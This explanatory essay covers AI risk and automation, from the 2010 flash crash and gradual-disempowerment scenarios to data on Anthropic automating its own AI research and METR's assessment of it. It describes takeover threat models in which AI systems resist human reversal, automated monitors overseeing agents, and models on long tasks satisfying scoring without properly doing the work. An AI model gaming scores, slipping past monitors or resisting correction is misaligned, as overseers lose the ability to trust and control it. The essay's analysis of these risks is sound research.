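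A joint staff report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulators of shares and futures, describes what happened on 6 May 2010. The main American share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. A large investor wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used an algorithm that each minute sold an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

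Mother Jones (2010) and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quote the official timings:

- 2:32 p.m.: the algorithm starts selling.
- 2:41 to 2:44: the price of the E-Mini falls by about 3%, as high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, sell too.
- 2:45:13 to 2:45:27: the high-frequency traders pass the same contracts back and forth among themselves. They trade more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but end up holding only about 200 more than before.
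- 2:45:28: an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange pauses trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When it resumes, buyers return and the price begins to rise.

By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. The same investor had earlier taken five hours to sell 75,000, with people handling part of the sale. The 9% rule would have been reasonable on a normal day, when high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May much of the volume came from programs trading with one another. If 27,000 trades left only 200 contracts with buyers who kept them, the rule would still have justified selling another 2,400 in the next minute. Every program was doing roughly what its owner had wanted. The high-frequency firms, for example, did not want to hold contracts in a falling market, so their programs sold them on.

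The pause worked because people had decided in advance when trading should stop and had a machine stop it, since officials could not have called a meeting in five seconds. It restored only partial control because it covered the futures but not individual shares. Some shares and funds traded at one cent at 2:47, well after the futures had begun to recover. Nasdaq later cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the market. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index, which had dropped by nearly 1,000 points, closed 348 down.

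The crash was over long before regulators understood it. They published preliminary findings on 18 May and the full explanation on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). This delay is an example of the problem Wiener described. The programs were still in place when trading restarted after the pause, so the rule ended the emergency but did not reduce the market's dependence on them.

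A market can stop for five seconds at almost no cost, and anyone can see that a sound company is worth more than a cent a share. People would find it much harder to notice and stop an automated system that went wrong over several years while its results still looked good.

### Failures that look like success

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described such a failure in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). His scenario starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, which doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, summarizes it clearly. People and institutions also find measurable goals easier to pursue, but the gap is much wider for machine learning. In the scenario, as AI improves, society gets better at hitting its measurable targets and keeps pursuing them after they no longer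 reflect what anyone wanted.

A city might hire an AI system to reduce complaints about its services. At first, complaints would fall because the system gets potholes filled. After the easy repairs, it could reduce complaints with less effort by making the complaint form tedious or sending residents soothing replies. The mayor would still see complaints falling. If she asked a second AI system whether residents were satisfied, it may have much the same fault if its makers trained it to give answers that mayors rate highly.

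In the comments, Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained that the post misled readers into thinking its scenarios involved no robot armies seizing control. Christiano agreed that such armies were important in the second part, but did not see them as a short-term concern in the first, where he assumes that developers have managed to build systems that avoid killing people. When things have gone wrong in that scenario, recordings of what the machines do still look fine, and seeing the problem would require grasping facts too complicated for a human being. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he described a world in which very few people understand the most important domains. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained that nobody would be able to reverse the changes by then because almost everyone acting in the world would oppose it, and most of those actors would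 be AI systems.

Shulman replied in the comments on the post that such a halfway state would not last. He argued that if AI systems were fairly well aligned with human wishes, people would immediately use them to build better ones and to undo damage such as manipulation by click-maximising websites. If people had lost the ability to do that, they would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano partly agreed. He expected the dangerous systems to arrive only shortly before the singularity, so the period he described might seem brief to an onlooker, and his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. His slow failure is therefore less of an alternative to an intelligence explosion than it first appears. Shulman's remedy also works only if the people who could repair the damage want to. The owner of a website that earns money from clicks has a reason to let the manipulation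 continue, even with the tools to stop it.

Andrew Critch put that kind of incentive at the centre of his own scenarios. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in 2021, he described processes that tend to reach the same end whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. One person may wander off, or the leader may drop to the back, and the group still arrives. Critch thought that competition to produce could work in the same way, and he illustrated it with a story about a "production web":

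1. Companies adopt software that manages staff and makes business decisions. Companies that hold back fall behind.
2. The most automated companies trade with one another, because they can close deals faster. Between them they come to supply materials, buildings, machines and electricity, and no longer need the rest of the economy.
3. They sell people excellent goods very cheaply. Courts that judge companies by their effect on consumers find no harm.
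4. Countries that regulate the companies loosely grow rich, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence.
5. People realise that the companies are working against their long-term interests. Governments find that they could close the companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.
6. The companies use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

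Critch told three versions of the story. In one, managers automate their jobs first, in another, engineers do, and in the third, the banks keep pace by automating themselves. All three end the same way, so he doubted that fixing or closing a particular company could prevent that outcome.

The last step, from full automation to extinction, is hard to explain if the companies do what their shareholders want. Such a company could trade in the web as efficiently as the others, and it would have no reason to poison its shareholders' water. Critch avoids this difficulty by supposing that the companies' real goals are opaque products of their early training and no longer match what any person wants. Competition may explain why companies automate everything, but extinction in this story also requires badly specified goals, or damage that no single owner has to pay for.

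### Why institutions that need people tend to serve them

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to society as a whole, where people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because these institutions need people to function. This need is easy to overlook because no economy or state has ever existed without it.

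A government needs people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs them to staff his police. This limits what a government can do, whether or not the constitution mentions it. If it ruins its workers, it has less to tax. If it wants an educated workforce, it has to pay for schools, and educated people tend to demand a say. If it orders its troops to fire on a crowd, they may refuse, since their own families could be there.

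States that rely on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Their rulers can pay the army and the leading families without taxing the public, and are often less attentive to the public as a result. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Norway's example supports the view that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, but it is not a full test, because the state still needs Norwegians to run the country and pay taxes. A state that drew its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated forces would need its citizens far less than any oil state has.

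Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. An employer who can copy an AI worker for the cost of computing power, and who pays no social security contributions on it, has good reason to stop hiring people. Young people who expect this may not bother to train for the job, which leaves employers with even less choice. Kulveit and colleagues also present a simple model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete, so workers cannot tell from rising pay whether they are safe.

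The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have so far needed people to carry them. This has roughly limited how harmful they could become, because a belief that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without that limit. For now, though, most of this material has to attract a human audience.

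Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can run in either direction. The state can regulate companies and public opinion can restrain the state, but companies can also influence both. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to sway legislators and public attitudes. An AI company that has replaced its staff could do the same with larger profits, and favourable laws would then let it replace more people.

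Even a well-intentioned remedy can replace one form of dependence with another. Suppose a government taxes automated companies and pays every citizen an income. People no longer go hungry, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes, and their income lasts only as long as the government is willing to pay it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed downstream, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure that people's needs are met. The state would have to do most of that work.

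Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from a more severe, absolute kind. An example with invented figures shows how the first could lead to the second. Suppose people control the entire economy today, and their income grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 20% because AI systems increasingly produce for one another. After 20 years people are about 80% richer, but the economy is 38 times larger, so they direct less than 5% of it. This is relative disempowerment, and many people might be content with it. But the supply of land and energy does not grow 38-fold. If much of the other 95% of spending also goes toward them, their prices could rise faster than human incomes. People could then become unable to afford food and housing in a very rich world, which is absolute disempowerment.

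### Owners, voters and rebels

The most direct objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments. Shareholders collect the profits however few people a company employs, and voters can tax what the shareholders receive. Joy quoted a similar argument from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that robots would eventually force people out of a completely free market, but that governments could tax robot industries to support people in high style, perhaps for a long while.

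Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership and redistribution could keep people comfortable, but doubt that this would preserve people's power. They cite an argument by Beren Millidge (2025) about the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and lost influence to entrepreneurs. The precedent is only partly alarming, because the entrepreneurs were also people, and aristocrats who lost influence did not generally starve. Pensioners are a better example for the optimists. They do little paid work, yet in most rich democracies their benefits are among the hardest to cut. But pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to become pensioners themselves. An automated economy would lack these reasons for supporting people. The disagreement is about how long a legal right lasts once its holders have nothing else to bargain with, and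 there are few clear historical cases.

Another objection is that good AI advisers would warn people in time. Kulveit and colleagues recommend better forecasting tools and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. A warning alone would not have helped the two banks, since both could have known all the figures in advance and still dropped their checks. They lacked a reliable agreement to keep them. AI systems that could negotiate and monitor such agreements would do more good than ones that only predicted trouble. People would also have to trust the adviser, and a company that sells advice may profit from telling customers they can safely delegate more.

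People came to depend on steam power, electricity and computers, and on the whole lived far better as a result. Joy, despite his fears, thought the industrial revolution had improved life immeasurably. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, so displaced workers could move to tasks that still needed a person, but AI may be able to do those as well. If they are right, this history is much weaker evidence about AI, because the earlier machines left people necessary. But their answer is a forecast of how completely AI will replace human work, and anyone who expects people to remain useful in many roles can still appeal to the history.

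The most thorough criticism so far comes from Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?* He examined the gradual disempowerment scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock brings it down. He objects that both scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the harm, such as resistance. People who lose their jobs or influence tend to organise. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, and so may organise more effectively. Warnings also come from people who have not lost out. *The Invisible Future*, a reply to Joy's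 article, recalls that Einstein and Oppenheimer, who did not oppose technology, were among the first to urge caution about nuclear technology.

Jedlička is right that the scenarios make people too passive, but his examples do not show that resistance succeeds. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", backed by money and political power, to form among people whose livelihoods depend on AI. The conflict would then look much like the one in Critch's story, where a government cannot close the companies without fighting the people who live off them. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, but suppose that states with advanced AI could predict and suppress it. That may be true at a late stage, but it is a poor reason to expect little resistance earlier, while governments still need human police and soldiers.

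Jedlička also doubts that the whole world would follow one path. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, and China's ruling party tightly controls companies, so AI may spread at different speeds and under different rules. Kulveit and colleagues reply that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people, states that did not may end up with the strongest economies. The strength of this argument depends on how large the advantage is. Countries with generous labour protection have stayed rich and independent alongside countries without it, so a country can bear a moderate disadvantage. It might not withstand rivals whose economies grew many times faster or whose weapons were far better.

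### How hard it is to go back

All these arguments depend on lock-in, the process by which a choice becomes difficult to reverse once people have built on it. Jedlička gives the example of railways. Britain settled its "gauge war" between incompatible track widths by an Act of Parliament in 1846, and the United States had more than twenty gauges until the Civil War sped up the adoption of a single one. Once trains, stations and timetables all depend on one width, switching to a slightly better one is no longer worthwhile. Such lock-in is often harmless, and the British case shows that a legislature can settle on a standard while the network is still new.

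Reversing a handover to AI could become difficult in several ways, not necessarily all at once. At first it may only be expensive, as it was for the banks after their loan officers had gone, and a government that cared enough could pay for it. It gets harder once the people who would have taught the replacements have retired, because money cannot bring the skill back quickly. It gets harder again when many people earn their living from the new arrangement and vote to keep it. In the final state Christiano described, AI systems do most of the work a reversal would require, and would not cooperate.

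Precautions therefore cost least in the early stages. If a bank had kept a few loan officers in practice, it would have paid a small amount every year and could have expanded the group when needed. Its rival would have saved that amount and offered slightly cheaper loans. The precaution would probably have lasted only if a law or an agreement had required both banks to take it.

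## How far AI research has been handed to AI, and what that has done to its speed

AI companies face the same pressure as the two banks, and some of the work they hand over to AI is building better AI. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this handover. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published figures on its own handover and let outside reviewers examine internal records.

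### Code, experiments and research judgement

The handover has gone furthest in code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because a program may take 300 lines to do what 100 could. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed.

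Claude also handles engineering problems with few instructions. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting that caused the crashes, a search that would normally have taken two to three days. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded.

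People cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes too. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had made and missed those mistakes, so the test gives little idea of how well Claude catches its own. A reviewer with the same training as the writer may overlook the same mistakes.

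Running experiments towards a fixed goal is Claude's strongest area in research. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, so Claude overtook skilled people on this task within a year. The speedup depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

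In a project from April 2026, Claude agents had more freedom. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. Their task was to find out how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose the weak model gets 60% on a test, and the strong model gets 80% when researchers train it on correct answers. The goal is to train the strong model with only the weak one's help and get as close to 80% as possible. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, which in this example would mean a score of 64.6%. The agents closed 97%, which would mean 79.4%.

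The agents worked for 800 hours, while two people working 40 hours each would have had 80, so the comparison exaggerates how much better the agents were hour for hour. The extra hours matter less for cost, since the agents used only about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. The agents could also work in parallel. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The most serious limitation is that the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. An agent that tries hundreds of ideas against one score may find something that works only under the conditions of that test.

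Skill at deciding what to try next is harder to measure, because nobody sees what a different choice would have led to. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models each session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

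The 64% figure does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At these rates, Claude would beat the researcher in more than half of all decisions only if the researcher chose badly in over two-thirds of them (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 is about 0.5). Researchers at a leading company are unlikely to go wrong that often. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of improvement, and the low figure on strong moves shows that the judge does not simply prefer whatever Claude suggests.

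Claude is further behind people in choosing what to work on. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain there, in both engineering and research, and that people are still better at judging which problems are worth solving, which results to believe and when to give up on an approach. One objection is that these choices matter most, so an AI without good judgement is only a capable assistant.

Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from brilliant ideas, and that Claude is good at this work. Even if Claude's judgement never improved, the company says, each researcher could direct far more work than before. This is a reasonable case for expecting faster research, but a weaker one for expecting research to need no people, since somebody would still have to choose the direction.

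### How long a task AI can finish

Many forecasts of automated research rely on task horizons. An AI's task horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 3's horizon on software tasks was about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7's was about 90 minutes a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about twelve hours a year after that.

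Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time for models' task horizons as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that pace, horizons grow about sevenfold in a year, so a twelve-hour horizon would become about 85 hours, or roughly two working weeks. It is hard to check whether horizons are still growing this fast. To measure a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Understanding AI pointed out that Opus 4.6 already solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. METR could only establish that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and several later models have no figure.

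Scores on the long tasks also somewhat overstate the models' ability. On tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate because the model had satisfied the scoring without properly doing the work. A company that delegates such a task needs a person or another system to catch this.

A 50% success rate is useful only where failures are easy to spot. OpenAI's internal data from 2026 gave a horizon of about 15 minutes of human work at 80% success. This differs from METR's figures partly because the standard is stricter, but probably more because of the choice of tasks. METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas work inside a company often depends on knowing what colleagues want.

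A stricter standard doesn't necessarily mean slower growth. METR's 50% and 80% horizons grow at about the same pace, so the ratio between them stays roughly constant. If the 80% horizon is always a fifth of the 50% horizon and both double every 129 days, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 300 days after the 50% horizon does. OpenAI's figure is therefore good evidence that AI could not be trusted with long pieces of research when the company collected the data, but weak evidence about how long that will last.

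### The automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic began to measure how much of its own research AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this alongside figures on how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company calls the first measure the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, with six levels from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the most important ones:

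- AL0: AI plays no part.
- AL3, "collaborates": AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI identifies a problem, decides what work it needs, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, all without a person.

Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It had a substantial part in more than 90% of the work (AL3 or above), mostly under close direction. No area had reached AL5.

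The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much it speeds up research. If people spent no time on the 26% that Claude leads and as long as before on the rest, they would finish the work 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people still supervise the part it leads.

New work can also raise the share of tasks that AI leads. Suppose people lead all 100 of a team's tasks, and the team then gives agents 35 minor tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. AI now leads 26% of the tasks, though the team has not handed over any of its original work. This probably happens to some extent at Anthropic. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

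Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so the result depends on what people wrote down. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company admits the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure of 26%, but they don't explain as well why it rose from under 1% in six months, unless how people recorded their work changed just as sharply.

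Anthropic has also delegated much of the checking. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, or over 20,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and passed around 50 of the most urgent cases to people. People could not read all the flagged records, so the quality of human supervision at this scale depends heavily on how well the software chooses those 50.

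### Asking people how much faster they work

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

A 2025 METR trial is the standard reason for distrusting people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Joel Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the trial's summary.

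The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is now out of date. In a short progress report on a second trial, METR (2026) found some evidence that AI was now speeding developers up. But some developers expected so much from AI that they avoided the trial, or held back tasks they might have to do without it. The missing tasks were the ones where they expected AI to help most, so METR's estimate was probably a lower bound. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, but METR thought the developers' expectations were the main reason for their reluctance. It concluded that the trial's design was no longer reliable. The reluctance is also a sign of reliance on AI, since some developers would not work without it even when paid.

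People may also answer honestly and still give a misleading figure. In a survey from May, METR (2026) separated the speed AI adds from the value it adds. An engineer who uses AI to finish a week's clean-up in an hour is 40 times as fast at it. If nobody would have bothered with the clean-up otherwise, the company has gained much less than a week of useful work. METR therefore expects reports of speed to be higher than reports of value, although it acknowledges that value is harder for people to estimate.

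METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based its view of Claude's research ability mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the models had scored close to the maximum on most of the formal tests. METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

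Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate the gain from the eightfold rise in code. Suppose that researchers once spent half their time coding and half on other things, and that every project needs fixed amounts of both. Even if coding became instant, they could complete only twice as many projects, and so would write twice as much code. To reach eight times as much, they must either have become faster at the other half of the job or now use more code for each project. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models and found that in all of them coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

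Others at METR disagree with him, and the result holds only if each new line of code is as good and as concise as an old one. A commenter on Kwa's note added that, in their experience, easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before. If the same is true of researchers, they would write far more code but make few extra discoveries.

When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments still need computing power. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, Redwood Research estimated that if AI really made researchers four times as fast, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood doubted the fourfold claim and estimated that AI had made researchers about 1.55 times as fast.

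### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR's staff worked on from 12 August to 29 October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what they could examine. The list included test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, figures on staffing and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests.

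METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

METR also judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only statistical uncertainty, because it also reflects doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. Press accounts quote both ranges, and thezvi calls the wider one a confidence interval, though METR gave it as a judgement.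 Some of METR's own team disagreed with the central estimate.

Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's later figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

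METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI; Infobae reports its estimate as about 80%, which is very uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the additional 1.0. Without AI, progress would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). This agrees with Anthropic's assessment in August, reported by Benzinga (2026), that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had lowered its confidence in that assessment, and METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

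The 1.7 is also close to the 1.75 that Redwood Research expected if researchers became four times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the best internal model now estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If Redwood's estimate reflects a simple power law, in which each doubling of researchers' speed multiplies progress by the same factor, a true twelvefold gain would make progress about 2.7 times as fast. That is well above 1.7, which suggests that the staff exaggerated or were speeding up less important work. METR treated their answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence.

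The index began to rise faster around October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. AI can greatly speed up research through assistance, even without full autonomy.

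METR looked at algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no sign of a bottleneck (a slow or scarce input that limits the whole process) that would stop progress within the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version.

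Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The risk of speeding up other developers is a real difficulty for anyone who wants this research to be public, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in withholding the details, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement much more on the causes than on the index.

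### One acceleration or a continuing one

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. If the index rose by 10 points a year then and 19 points a year now, the ratio is 1.9. If a more typical earlier rate was 13 points, the ratio is less than 1.5. In the other direction, the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become in practice.

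The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to verify. Companies can train AI more easily on these tasks because a computer can mark the answers. Progress on them could double while progress in choosing research projects hardly changed. METR is more uncertain about broader and less well-defined work.

Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training, can track AI progress without test questions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of this loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar record a month earlier, and loss has fallen over time at both companies. But pretraining loss would not reflect even large gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

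The ideal way to isolate AI's contribution would be an experiment in which some research teams worked without AI for months. No leading company is likely to do this while its rivals keep using AI, and METR's second trial showed that even individual developers resist working without it. METR therefore had to infer AI's contribution from internal records and interviews.

For the explosion argument, it matters most whether progress is still accelerating or has settled at a higher speed, which is hard to tell from one year of data. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year. If AI assistance lifts the rate to 19 and it stays there, the index gains 19 points in the first year and 19 in the second. If the rate instead climbs steadily from 10 to 28 over the first year, the index also gains 19 points that year, but it gains 37 in the second if the rate keeps climbing at the same pace. METR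 saw indications that some growth rates had risen again recently, which would fit a rate that is still climbing, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is wide enough to allow either.

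## Why smarter machines might build still smarter ones

One company's record over one year cannot show whether AI progress will keep accelerating. The main reason for expecting it to is an argument much older than the data. Good's 1965 version has five steps, although Good left the fourth unstated:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
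3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each of those machines could design a successor that is better again by a worthwhile margin.
5. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

The conclusion depends on the fourth step, because even if a machine designed one better successor, the next improvement might be tiny or take a century.

### Chalmers's three premises

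David Chalmers, who had earlier written with Andy Clark about Otto's notebook, wanted critics of the argument to say exactly which part they rejected. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

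1. Unless a defeater intervenes, somebody will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his claim about speed is much weaker than Good's or Kurzweil's.

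The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses, which Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter. He argued that people would eventually reach AI++ without machines, because average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade and cultures develop too. Chalmers replied that 300 years at that rate would add 90 points, which might amount to AI+ but would be nowhere near the gap between a person and a mouse.

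Chalmers gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a subtle problem with the second reason. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders about it lives on such a planet, so its appearance on Earth is poor evidence that it is easy to produce. Chalmers then relied mainly on the argument from simulating the brain. This part of the debate matters less now, because the AI systems that carry out research came from machine learning, which requires neither copying a brain nor repeating evolution.

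The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain has the same limitation, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. But the premise needs only a small extension, from the intelligence of an average person to just above that of the most intelligent person.

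### The proportionality thesis

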